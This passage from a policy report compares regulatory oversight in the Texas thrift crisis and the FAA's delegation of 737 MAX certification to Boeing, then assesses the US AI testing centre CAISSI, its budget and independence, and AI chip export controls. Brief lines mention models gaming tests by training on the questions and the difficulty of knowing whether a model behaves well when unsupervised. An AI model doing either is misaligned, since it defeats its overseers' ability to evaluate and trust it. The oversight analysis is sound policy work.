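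The surge improved supervisors' ability to find out and judge much more than their ability to enforce. Closing an insolvent thrift meant paying its depositors, and the insurance fund could not afford to. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), puts the fund's reserves at $5.6 billion at the end of 1984. By then, 71 thrifts with assets of $14.8 billion were insolvent even under the lenient accounting rules. The Governor's Task Force on the Savings and Loan Industry's *Report to the Honorable William P. Clements, Jr* (1988) found that 103 of the 281 thrifts in Texas had negative net worth in September 1987. The authorities had installed managers to run 80 Texas thrifts, which together were losing about $4.5 billion a year.

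The government borrowed staff again in 1989, on a larger scale. That March, the FDIC counted 831 examiners from four agencies working on insolvent thrifts and expected the peak to last three or four months.

### Oil, property and deregulation

Texas would have had a banking disaster even with a full staff of thrift supervisors. FDIC's *History of the Eighties* counts 425 Texas commercial banks that failed in the 1980s, including nine of the state's ten largest bank holding companies. Those banks had different supervisors, who had not moved. If the oil and property boom also drove the thrifts' lending, the study might attribute effects of the Texas economy to the empty office in Little Rock.

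Kandrac and Schlusche tested this with three other comparisons. They compared Arkansas, which was in the ninth district, with neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district; both states produced little oil. They also compared the ninth district with five other oil states, and Texas with the rest of its own district. The oil-state figures come from their 2019 conference slides, and the ranges below are calculated from the standard errors.

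| Comparison | Extra risky lending, in points of assets | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth district and all other districts | 3.3 | 1.7 to 4.8 |
| Arkansas and Missouri | 5.0 | 0.9 to 9.1 |
| Ninth district and five other oil states | 2.9 | −0.2 to 6.1 |
| Texas and the rest of the ninth district | −0.5 | −3.2 to 2.3 |

If oil explained the effect, it should have been small in Arkansas and large in Texas. The estimates show neither, though their ranges are wide. The effect was also similar for thrifts with high and low net worth, which counts against the idea that the district's thrifts were taking risks to recover from some local loss.

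In the most persuasive test, Kandrac and Schlusche matched each thrift with two commercial banks in the same district that had similar size, funding and lending. The banks could make the same property loans in the same towns, but they had kept their supervisors. Their risky lending did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The study describes the estimated rise as a thousandth of the thrifts', but the standard errors suggest that the bank estimate is given as a fraction and the thrift estimate as a percentage, which would make it about a tenth. Even then, the local economy would leave most of the thrifts' increase unexplained.

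Deregulation is harder to separate from the result than the oil slump is. Congress had let thrifts into riskier business in 1980 and 1982. Those laws applied to federally chartered thrifts in every district, so they cannot explain why the ninth district diverged from the others. But they did allow its thrifts to take dangerous risks. If the office had moved in 1975, when thrifts did little except lend on houses, losing the 37 supervisors might hardly have mattered.

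Most of the damage also occurred outside the study's sample. A former president of the Dallas bank told the Governor's Task Force on the Savings and Loan Industry that 95% of the problem thrifts in Texas had state charters. The former president had some reason to shift blame to the state, but state-chartered thrifts held 86% of the industry's assets in Texas at the end of 1986. The study therefore gives a credible estimate of how losing supervisors affects firms when the rules stay fixed, but it is much weaker evidence about what caused the Texas crisis.

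Research on other periods supports this. In *Bank Supervision*, a review of the field, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) concluded that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but they found less agreement about its drawbacks. Correia and colleagues studied banks that alternated between federal and state examiners, where chance decided which banks got the stricter federal examiners early in the 2008 financial crisis. Officials closed more of the banks with federal examiners, closed them sooner and lost less money on them, but those banks also lent less.

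### What carries over to frontier AI

Thrift owners had an unusually strong motive to take risks, since they kept the gains while the insurance fund covered depositors' losses. AI developers have no deposit insurance, but they too would not bear all the consequences of harming strangers, so their motive is similar but probably weaker. Frontier developers are also so few that two capable officials could visit each of them every month. The study therefore can't be used to predict how much more risk a developer would take if nobody were checking. Its finding about capital is easier to apply to AI, because any firm that reports on its own safety can choose the more flattering measure when no outsider is likely to question it.

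Thrift supervisors could recognise a bad loan because they had decades of defaults to learn from, but their skill had limits. The Governor's Task Force judged that staff used to home mortgages were "ill-equipped" to review complicated construction loans, and examiners had no authority to grade loans by likelihood of repayment until 1987. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) quotes Kandrac and Schlusche's argument that if this supervisor restrained its firms despite being widely thought the least effective in the country, better supervisors should restrain theirs too.

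Officials overseeing frontier AI have no comparable record of disasters to teach them which test results come before one. METR's staff had unusual access to Anthropic and still could not settle how to interpret much of the evidence. Hacking is easier to judge, since a model either breaks into a test network or does not. It is much harder to establish whether a model will behave well when nobody is supervising it, and on that question an examiner of AI models would be in a worse position than Churchill and Brooks were.

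Borrowing staff worked in 1986 because eleven other districts employed people who applied the same rules to the same kind of firm and could start work on arrival. The United States has one centre for testing frontier models, so the nearest substitutes are testers in allied governments, in private bodies such as METR or in the developers themselves. Each would need access to confidential models, and the developers' own staff would have a conflict of interest. Borrowing also depends on other offices having staff to spare, as they did in 1986, when the shortage was confined to one district. The losses of 2025 ran across most of the federal government.

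Timing would also matter more with AI. The borrowed examiners took more than two years to reach the ninth district. At the current pace measured by METR, time horizons grow about 100-fold in two years, so staff brought in that late would face models very unlike the ones their predecessors had known. A government that wants this option would need to arrange it beforehand, with a list of qualified people, security clearances and agreed access to the models.

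Of the thrift regulators' powers, the power to close a firm carries over least to AI. Bank regulators have a standing procedure for taking over an insolvent institution, protecting its depositors and selling what remains, but no federal agency has an equivalent for an AI developer. The thrift case also shows the risk of relying on such a power. Officials left insolvent firms open for years for lack of money, and the Board had only about five enforcement lawyers through 1984. Closing a thrift late did at least stop its losses from growing, but if an AI developer has already released a model's weights (the files needed to run it), shutting down the company does not recover the copies.

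## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety checks delegated to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose to delegate most of its checking of new airliners to the companies that build them, whereas the thrift regulators lost their examiners through a botched office move. In delegated oversight, the regulated firm or a private body does the checking on the government's behalf. The best-documented failure of this approach is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

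### How a manufacturer approves its own designs

An airliner needs a type certificate, which approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. US law lets the FAA delegate work on both. Since 2009 it has done so mainly through Organization Designation Authorization, which lets an approved company appoint some of its own employees as authorised representatives. These employees inspect parts, review test results and decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. The company still pays and supervises them. The FAA is supposed to handle novel and safety-critical items itself, and it remains responsible for the final certificate.

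The FAA delegates partly because of the volume of work. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, counted about 700 FAA engineers and 250 inspectors for more than 1,600 manufacturers. The FAA replied that without the delegation scheme it would unacceptably delay aircraft production and repairs. Another reason to delegate is that manufacturers' engineers know their own products better than an outsider can. By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

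The FAA had delegated work for decades before 2009, but it had appointed many of the engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new scheme, Boeing's managers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce how many questions the specialists had to answer. This saved the FAA time, but an international review panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review or JATR (2019), found after the crashes that it also made it harder for a worried Boeing engineer to talk to someone in government.

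### The office that oversaw Boeing

Between 42 and 47 FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives, or one for every 32 to 36. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), which the House committee quotes, counted 42 employees and JATR counted 45, and both found about 1,500 representatives. The inspector general's next audit counted 47 employees, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. These figures cover all of Boeing's airliners, not only the MAX.

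Only 23 of the 42 were engineers, or one for every 65 representatives, and they also had their own certification work to do. JATR counted 24 engineers, of whom six were senior. It also found two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

Checking a sample can make up for a low ratio, but the 2015 audit found that the samples were often too small or aimed at the wrong things. One inspector, responsible for nearly 400 authorised employees at a manufacturer, reviewed the work of nine in a year, when a statistically sound sample would have been almost 60. About half of the 123 problems that FAA teams recorded at five companies were minor, such as a firm using its marketing name instead of its legal one.

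The same audit warned that the FAA could not tell whether it had enough staff. Its staffing model treated large and small companies alike and left out the Boeing office. The FAA promised to add the office and, by the end of March 2017, to give its teams tools to focus on the greatest risks. The FAA certified the MAX that month. In a 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had still not put a risk-based approach into practice.

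### How the flight-control software got through

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the airflow. Before both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

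Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA early but gave it little prominence. At a technical briefing in May 2012, MCAS took up two lines in 482 slides, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. In a simulator that year, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to SCSC, a British network of safety engineers. Boeing nevertheless assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would react promptly.

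Boeing then made the software much more powerful. At first, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In level flight the tail is only about 5 degrees from its nose-down limit, so two such movements could use up the whole range if the pilots did not counter them.

Boeing did not tell the FAA how large the software changes were or how they might affect safety, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). FAA staff who took part in the flight tests knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, Courthouse News reported. The engineers were therefore relying on an outdated description of the software.

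The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX review to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks, or 32%. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers, then delegated that too. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that Boeing never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

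The 2021 audit concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process, but the House committee accused Boeing of trying to keep critical information from regulators, airlines and pilots. Both can be right, because the process relied on Boeing for information that it did not always require the company to disclose. Oversight failed first at the "finding out" step of the five-step chain, so the FAA's engineers did not know about the design and could not judge it.

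### Pressure on the authorised employees

In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the company's authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House committee found several cases in which representatives raised a safety concern inside Boeing but did not report it to the FAA, because no rule required them to. The 2021 audit concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make the representatives independent enough.

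Boeing then reorganised the unit. An expert panel ordered by Congress published its findings in 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations. It judged that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide whom Boeing furloughs first.

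Pressure does not always change the result of an inspection. The FAA proposed a fine of $184,522 over an allegation that Boeing had pressured representatives or interfered with their inspection of a 787 in February 2020. But the FAA said the representatives had done their job properly, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Surveys cannot show how often representatives give in and approve something unsafe. The FAA would have to recheck a good sample of their decisions to find out, and that would take skilled staff, which delegation was meant to reduce the need for.

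### Powers withdrawn and returned

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The FAA takes over airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX |
| 2020 | Congress restricts the delegation of safety-critical design work |
| 2022 | The FAA takes over 787 certificates and renews Boeing's wider authorisation for three years instead of five |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing MAX and 787 certificates in alternate weeks |
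| July 2026 | The FAA lets Boeing issue all of these certificates again |

In 2019 the FAA took back the power to check each finished MAX against its approved design, but those checks would not have caught the MCAS fault, because it was in the design itself. Boeing kept its wider authorisation to approve design work. The 2020 law did address design. It bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as how fast a pilot will react, as a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell explains (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

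The FAA nearly acted too early in giving Boeing back the power to issue certificates. In August 2023 the officials overseeing Boeing asked their superiors to approve the change, saying that quality was improving, although according to Cantwell's letter FAA inspections were finding more problems. The superiors had still not decided in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That October the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the processes were not effective and recommended that the FAA set measurable conditions for giving powers back.

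The alternating weeks were a better basis for the decision. The FAA said results were comparable whether its own staff or Boeing's issued the certificates (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The comparison is limited because Boeing's employees knew the FAA was watching. They also certified different aircraft from the FAA's inspectors, so similar totals do not prove they would have caught the same defects. But the FAA could make the comparison only because it had kept inspectors who could do the job themselves.

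*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production. That is a sensible use of scarce staff if the FAA keeps them. Federal aviation safety staffing fell in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* lists recruiting, training and keeping inspectors among the agency's continuing difficulties.

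### The defence of delegation

Flying became far safer while the FAA was delegating more, so the system was not reckless, whatever its faults. Two months before the first MAX crash, the agency said that US deaths per 100 million airline passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. One passenger died in an accident on a US airline between 2010 and 2018.

The American safety record is still weak evidence for the scheme that certified the MAX. It leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. More than half of the 20 years came before the scheme was fully in force, and many aircraft flying in the 2010s had designs the FAA approved under the older arrangements. Better engines, training and air traffic control also reduced accidents, so the national trend cannot isolate the effect of delegation. The House committee notes that regulators had to ground both the 787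 and the MAX, two airliners Boeing developed under the new scheme.

The FAA could have overseen Boeing more closely while still delegating, although defenders also argue that there is no realistic alternative. They are right that the FAA could not do everything itself. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 representatives with government employees would more than double the 950 engineers and inspectors that the FAA had for the whole industry in 2015, and the FAA would have to persuade many of those representatives to leave Boeing. Doubling the FAA office that oversees Boeing, by contrast, would have taken about 42 more people, or 4% of those 950. The FAA also began the MAX project intending to keep 59 of the 87 tasks, so it presumably thought it could do more than the 12 it ended up keeping.

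### What a regulator has to keep

JATR concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA stays sufficiently involved. This suggests that delegation works only if the regulator keeps enough skill to notice the manufacturer's mistakes. The House committee believed that FAA specialists would probably have recognised the danger of MCAS if they had known its details. After the crashes, when its engineers knew where to look, the FAA (2021) identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as safety problems.

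The FAA's response to the Alaska Airlines accident is further evidence that regulators find more problems when they check more closely. About 35 FAA staff spent six weeks examining MAX production at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, giving roughly 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one or two weeks. They recorded 97 alleged breaches at Boeing, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Many of the problems could have been found earlier, as was also true of those the borrowed thrift examiners found in 1986.

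Oversight takes more than skilled reviewers. Gates reports that, in the inspector general's view, even an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's assessment. After two 787 batteries caught fire in 2013, accident investigators found that the FAA had reviewed Boeing's safety assessment of one of them and missed that it was incomplete. In a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables, the FAA had the expertise but was unwilling to act on it. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

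This single case therefore supports the condition only moderately. It shows that delegation can fail badly when the regulator cannot spot a wrong answer, but not how many experts would have been enough. Investigators also studied the MAX because it crashed, while the same small office oversaw Boeing's other airliners and most of what the representatives approved caused no accident. Unlike the thrift study, the MAX investigations had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much safer the aircraft would have been with twice as many FAA engineers.

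The condition is probably harder to meet for frontier AI, including where governments rely on private audits of developers. AI evaluators don't have decades of past failures to draw on, as FAA engineers and thrift supervisors do. Keeping up with changes would also be harder, because AI developers can alter a model within weeks of an evaluation. The FAA lost track of one piece of software that Boeing revised during a five-year certification.

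## The US government's testing centre for frontier models

No US agency certifies AI models the way the FAA certifies airliners. The closest equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. CAISSI cannot block a release, and it gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

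### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023, under the name US AI Safety Institute, at a summit on AI safety in Britain. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* lists Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director, from February 2024, and $10 million as its initial budget. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies.

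In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and turned its attention towards national security and foreign AI. A second renaming followed in autumn 2026, around the time an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. The second renaming seems to have changed little besides the name.

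The 2025 change was more fundamental. In March 2026 NIST (2026) presented five priorities for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing American models for danger was not a separate priority, but the mandate on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes it and covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. The mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These duties can conflict, because finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

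### Voluntary agreements

CAISI gets access to models by signing agreements with developers. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Assessment after release can cover later changes to a model, but only if CAISI learns of them.

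An executive order also asks developers to submit new models for review, but this too is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department can restrict exports, a power it used on AI models in 2026, but the centre cannot demand documents, fine anyone or delay a launch. A voluntary system works worst with developers that have something to hide, because they can decline.

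*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the White House consider whether the government needs an incident reporting system backed by subpoenas, a right of access to models for safety tests, and authority over large computing facilities. It also says existing law may be enough for the centre's core work. That is plausible while the main developers cooperate, but existing law gives the government few options if one of them stops.

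Access can be uneven inside the government too. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were far better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency had also just been through a year of workforce cuts. But more staff would not have helped much without a model to test. IFP does not explain the delay, which could have come from Anthropic or from poor coordination in Washington.

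### Budget, leadership and publications

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It started with the same sum in 2024. The administration had asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, but the Associated Press was still reporting $10 million five weeks into that fiscal year.

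The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST is now acting director. The centre can test models without a permanent director, but someone who also runs NIST has less time to negotiate with developers, argue for funding or defend an unwelcome result.

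In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. The most recent assessment on its web page covers GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In April, the centre evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both developers had released their models' weights, so the centre could test them without anyone's permission. Evaluations of unreleased American models would tell the public more about future risks, but they depend on voluntary agreements.

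CAISSI still publishes guidance on how to test models, so the Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring uplift, the help an AI model gives someone beyond what they could do without it, and it is taking comments until February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It has also published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The centre's experts are still working, but outsiders can no longer see what they find when they test a particular model.

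### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

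Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Supporters of the change reply that a test result matters only if someone with power acts on it, and that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason for the change.

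Both sides could be right. Officials in the White House may get a faster decision when a test finds something alarming. But they may find it harder to report something their superiors do not want to hear, and nobody outside can correct a mistake in an evaluation that stays secret. Congress was asking about the missing reports two months before news of the move, and the assessment of GLM-5.2 came after Kratsios and Cairncross had begun to help manage the centre, so the timing does not show that White House involvement ended publication.

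A direct line to the president is reasonable in itself, and the FAS memo recommended one before these events. Under its plan, a law would make the centre's director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The centre would report to Congress every year, and the Government Accountability Office would review its work after three years. The 2026 arrangement offers some of the same access without those safeguards, so there is more reason to fear that the centre will lose its independence than there would be under the FAS plan. The hope that it will gain influence is less credible because its budget has not grown.

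Monitoring AI companies is the obvious next job for an office with the president's attention. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

### What an adequate centre would cost

IFP worked out what the centre would need to carry out the tasks the administration had given it, mostly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It put the centre's available funding in fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, from the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. A centre limited to basic evaluations and baseline standards would cost $26 million a year, and one equipped for every task would cost $84 million.

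IFP's main assumption is that every employee earns $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this salary by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000. It then adds 10% for further overheads, and to that total another 10% for contracts and 8% for computing, so each post costs about $350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18, or $454,000. Dividing each budget by that figure gives roughly the number of people it would support.

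| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Posts at IFP's rates |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Current appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $27 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped centre | 185 |

The centre could have more than 22 or 33 staff if other agencies or universities lend it people, or if it pays less than IFP assumes. It is still a small office, so moving three senior officials out of it is a significant change.

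IFP's figure of $84 million is at the high end of its own assumptions. Staff for its four areas of work cost $52 million, which covers about 149 posts. IFP allows one support post for every six to ten technical ones, which would bring the total to $74–79 million. Leadership posts may account for the rest.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. IFP concedes that a flat salary understates what senior technical staff cost, and it wants the centre to pay some of them above the normal federal limit. If the average salary in a centre of 185 people rose by $50,000 and other costs rose in proportion, the annual bill would grow by about $22 million. IFP also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move on to other work. That seems optimistic when time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Officials learn little from a test that every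 model passes or that no model can pass, so the centre would probably have to keep writing harder ones.

Only part of the $84 million is for oversight. Of the $52 million in staff costs, $24.6 million is for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million is for monitoring AI and running evaluations. The remaining $13.7 million is for work such as recruiting expertise, promoting American standards abroad and coordinating with industry. If support costs shrank in proportion, a centre that did only the testing and monitoring would cost about $62 million.

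The FAS memo uses a different method and estimates a similar annual cost, $67 million to $155 million for a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. But it adds $155 million to $275 million in setup costs, largely so that the government can hold a model's weights. Some tests need the weights, and a computer that stores them would be a target for foreign spies. The memo suggests 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, provided the facility could withstand an attack by a hostile state. IFP's 8% for computing comes to less than $6 million a year, which would not pay for such a facility. The $84 million centre would therefore have to forgo the most intrusive tests or run them on someone else's machines.

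Funding also takes time to build capacity. According to the memo, reaching full operation would take at least 18 months. In that time, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold at the current pace measured by METR.

### The comparison with Britain

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does, but this figure looks much too high. If $10 million is an eighth of the British institute's budget, Britain spends about $80 million. The British government spends roughly $1.8 trillion a year and the US federal government roughly $7 trillion, so the same share would be about $310 million. Scaling by the size of the two economies instead gives a little over $600 million. IFP may have counted only part of British public spending, which would make Britain's share look larger.

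The corrected figure is still about 30 times what CAISI receives. But a share of the budget is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. Comparing the amounts directly, $80 million against $10 million, is more useful and suggests that $84 million is a realistic cost for a serious national testing centre.

The government could find the money to raise the centre's funding from $15 million to $84 million. IFP reports that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible, so the increase would take about 9% of the flexible part. NIST's other laboratories would lose that money, and their work has value too. Still, the shortage reflects the priorities of Congress and the administration more than an inability to pay.

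### What NIST still produces

In July, NIST's other AI staff launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses private data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Keeping the data private matters because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill being tested. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST published a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations.

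In November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people on what to do when AI systems malfunction or are attacked or misused. A week later, NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them. CAISSI has an agreement to support evaluations of AI that federal agencies are considering buying. This gives it some influence without any new law, because developers that want government customers have a reason to cooperate.

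This work is useful and suggests that NIST's AI staff form a pocket of effectiveness, but nearly all of it helps other people test and manage AI. Even with a guide to measuring uplift, someone still has to test a new model to find out how much uplift it gives, and developers are free to ignore the guide.

### A chemistry test built by a company

In October CAISSI's partner Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published DualChem. The test measures how models handle chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, which are harder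 for a model to screen.

Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was. They usually answered even when they recognised that the answer could be misused. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

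The results are better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. A model that answers a question correctly may not help a novice who could have found the answer in a textbook or who lacks the skill to use it. Researchers could measure uplift directly by giving one group the model and another only ordinary sources, then comparing how well they did. DualChem is cheaper and quicker to repeat on each new model, but someone with chemical expertise still has to judge whether 67% is alarming.

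Relying on Scale is less risky than the FAA's reliance on Boeing, because Scale is not certifying its own product. The government chose chemistry as the subject, government staff worked with Scale's staff on the test, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that policy decisions must remain with the government. Buying tests could also free up scarce staff, since developing tests is the largest item in IFP's cost estimate.

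The arrangement still has weaknesses. Meta, an AI developer, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale in 2025, so a developer has a financial interest in the company writing the government's test. The test is also useful only if its questions stay secret from developers, and CAISSI depends on Scale to protect them. Scale and the centre were also slow, publishing a first test 20 months after they announced the partnership in February 2025.

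Fenkell said Scale could build more tests "over and over again across any domains" the government cares about. Accepting the offer would make sense only if CAISI kept enough chemists, biologists and security specialists to reject a bad test.

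## US export controls on AI chips and AI models

The US government has much stronger legal authority over exports than over AI itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can forbid a company to sell a product abroad, whereas CAISI can only ask for cooperation. BIS has used that power since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In June 2026, the department first used it to cut off access to an AI model.

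### How export controls work

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS decides on applications after consulting the departments of Defense, Energy and State. It also maintains the Entity List of foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. The rules cover technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

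The controls on AI chips began in October 2022, and BIS tightened them a year later. Training frontier AI takes thousands of specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A government that controls where the chips go has some control over who can train the most capable models, even if none of its officials could evaluate those models.

### More money, less experience

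BIS is not short of money in the way CAISSI is. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $235 million, and the administration has asked Congress for $450 million for 2027 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The other figures below come from the bureau head's testimony to Congress (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
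| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

In June 2025 the bureau had only 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so it seems to have roughly doubled that number in a year.

Over the same period, BIS lost many experienced staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, found that BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19%. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the unit that writes the rules and issues licences had left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's twelve most senior posts had changed hands. An office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff. GAO, the auditor for Congress, had recommended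 that the bureau plan its workforce to handle its growing workload. Commerce agreed, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further.

The average wait for an export licence rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to a letter from Senator Warren (2026) to the Commerce Department, even though BIS processed only 30,500 applications, down from nearly 38,000. Multiplying the number processed per day by the average wait suggests that the number pending at any moment rose by about 30%, from about 4,000 to about 5,200.

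Political control probably explains more of the licensing delays than the government shutdown or a fall in applications. Officials suspended all licensing for a time early in 2025, and Bloomberg's sources said that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every application. A person familiar with the bureau denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and told Bloomberg that companies had filed 15% fewer applications and that the 43-day shutdown had held up the work. But fewer applications should have shortened the wait, and the shutdown didn't begin until October. In the first half of the year, chip companies were already waiting an average of 76 days for licences to ship to allies.

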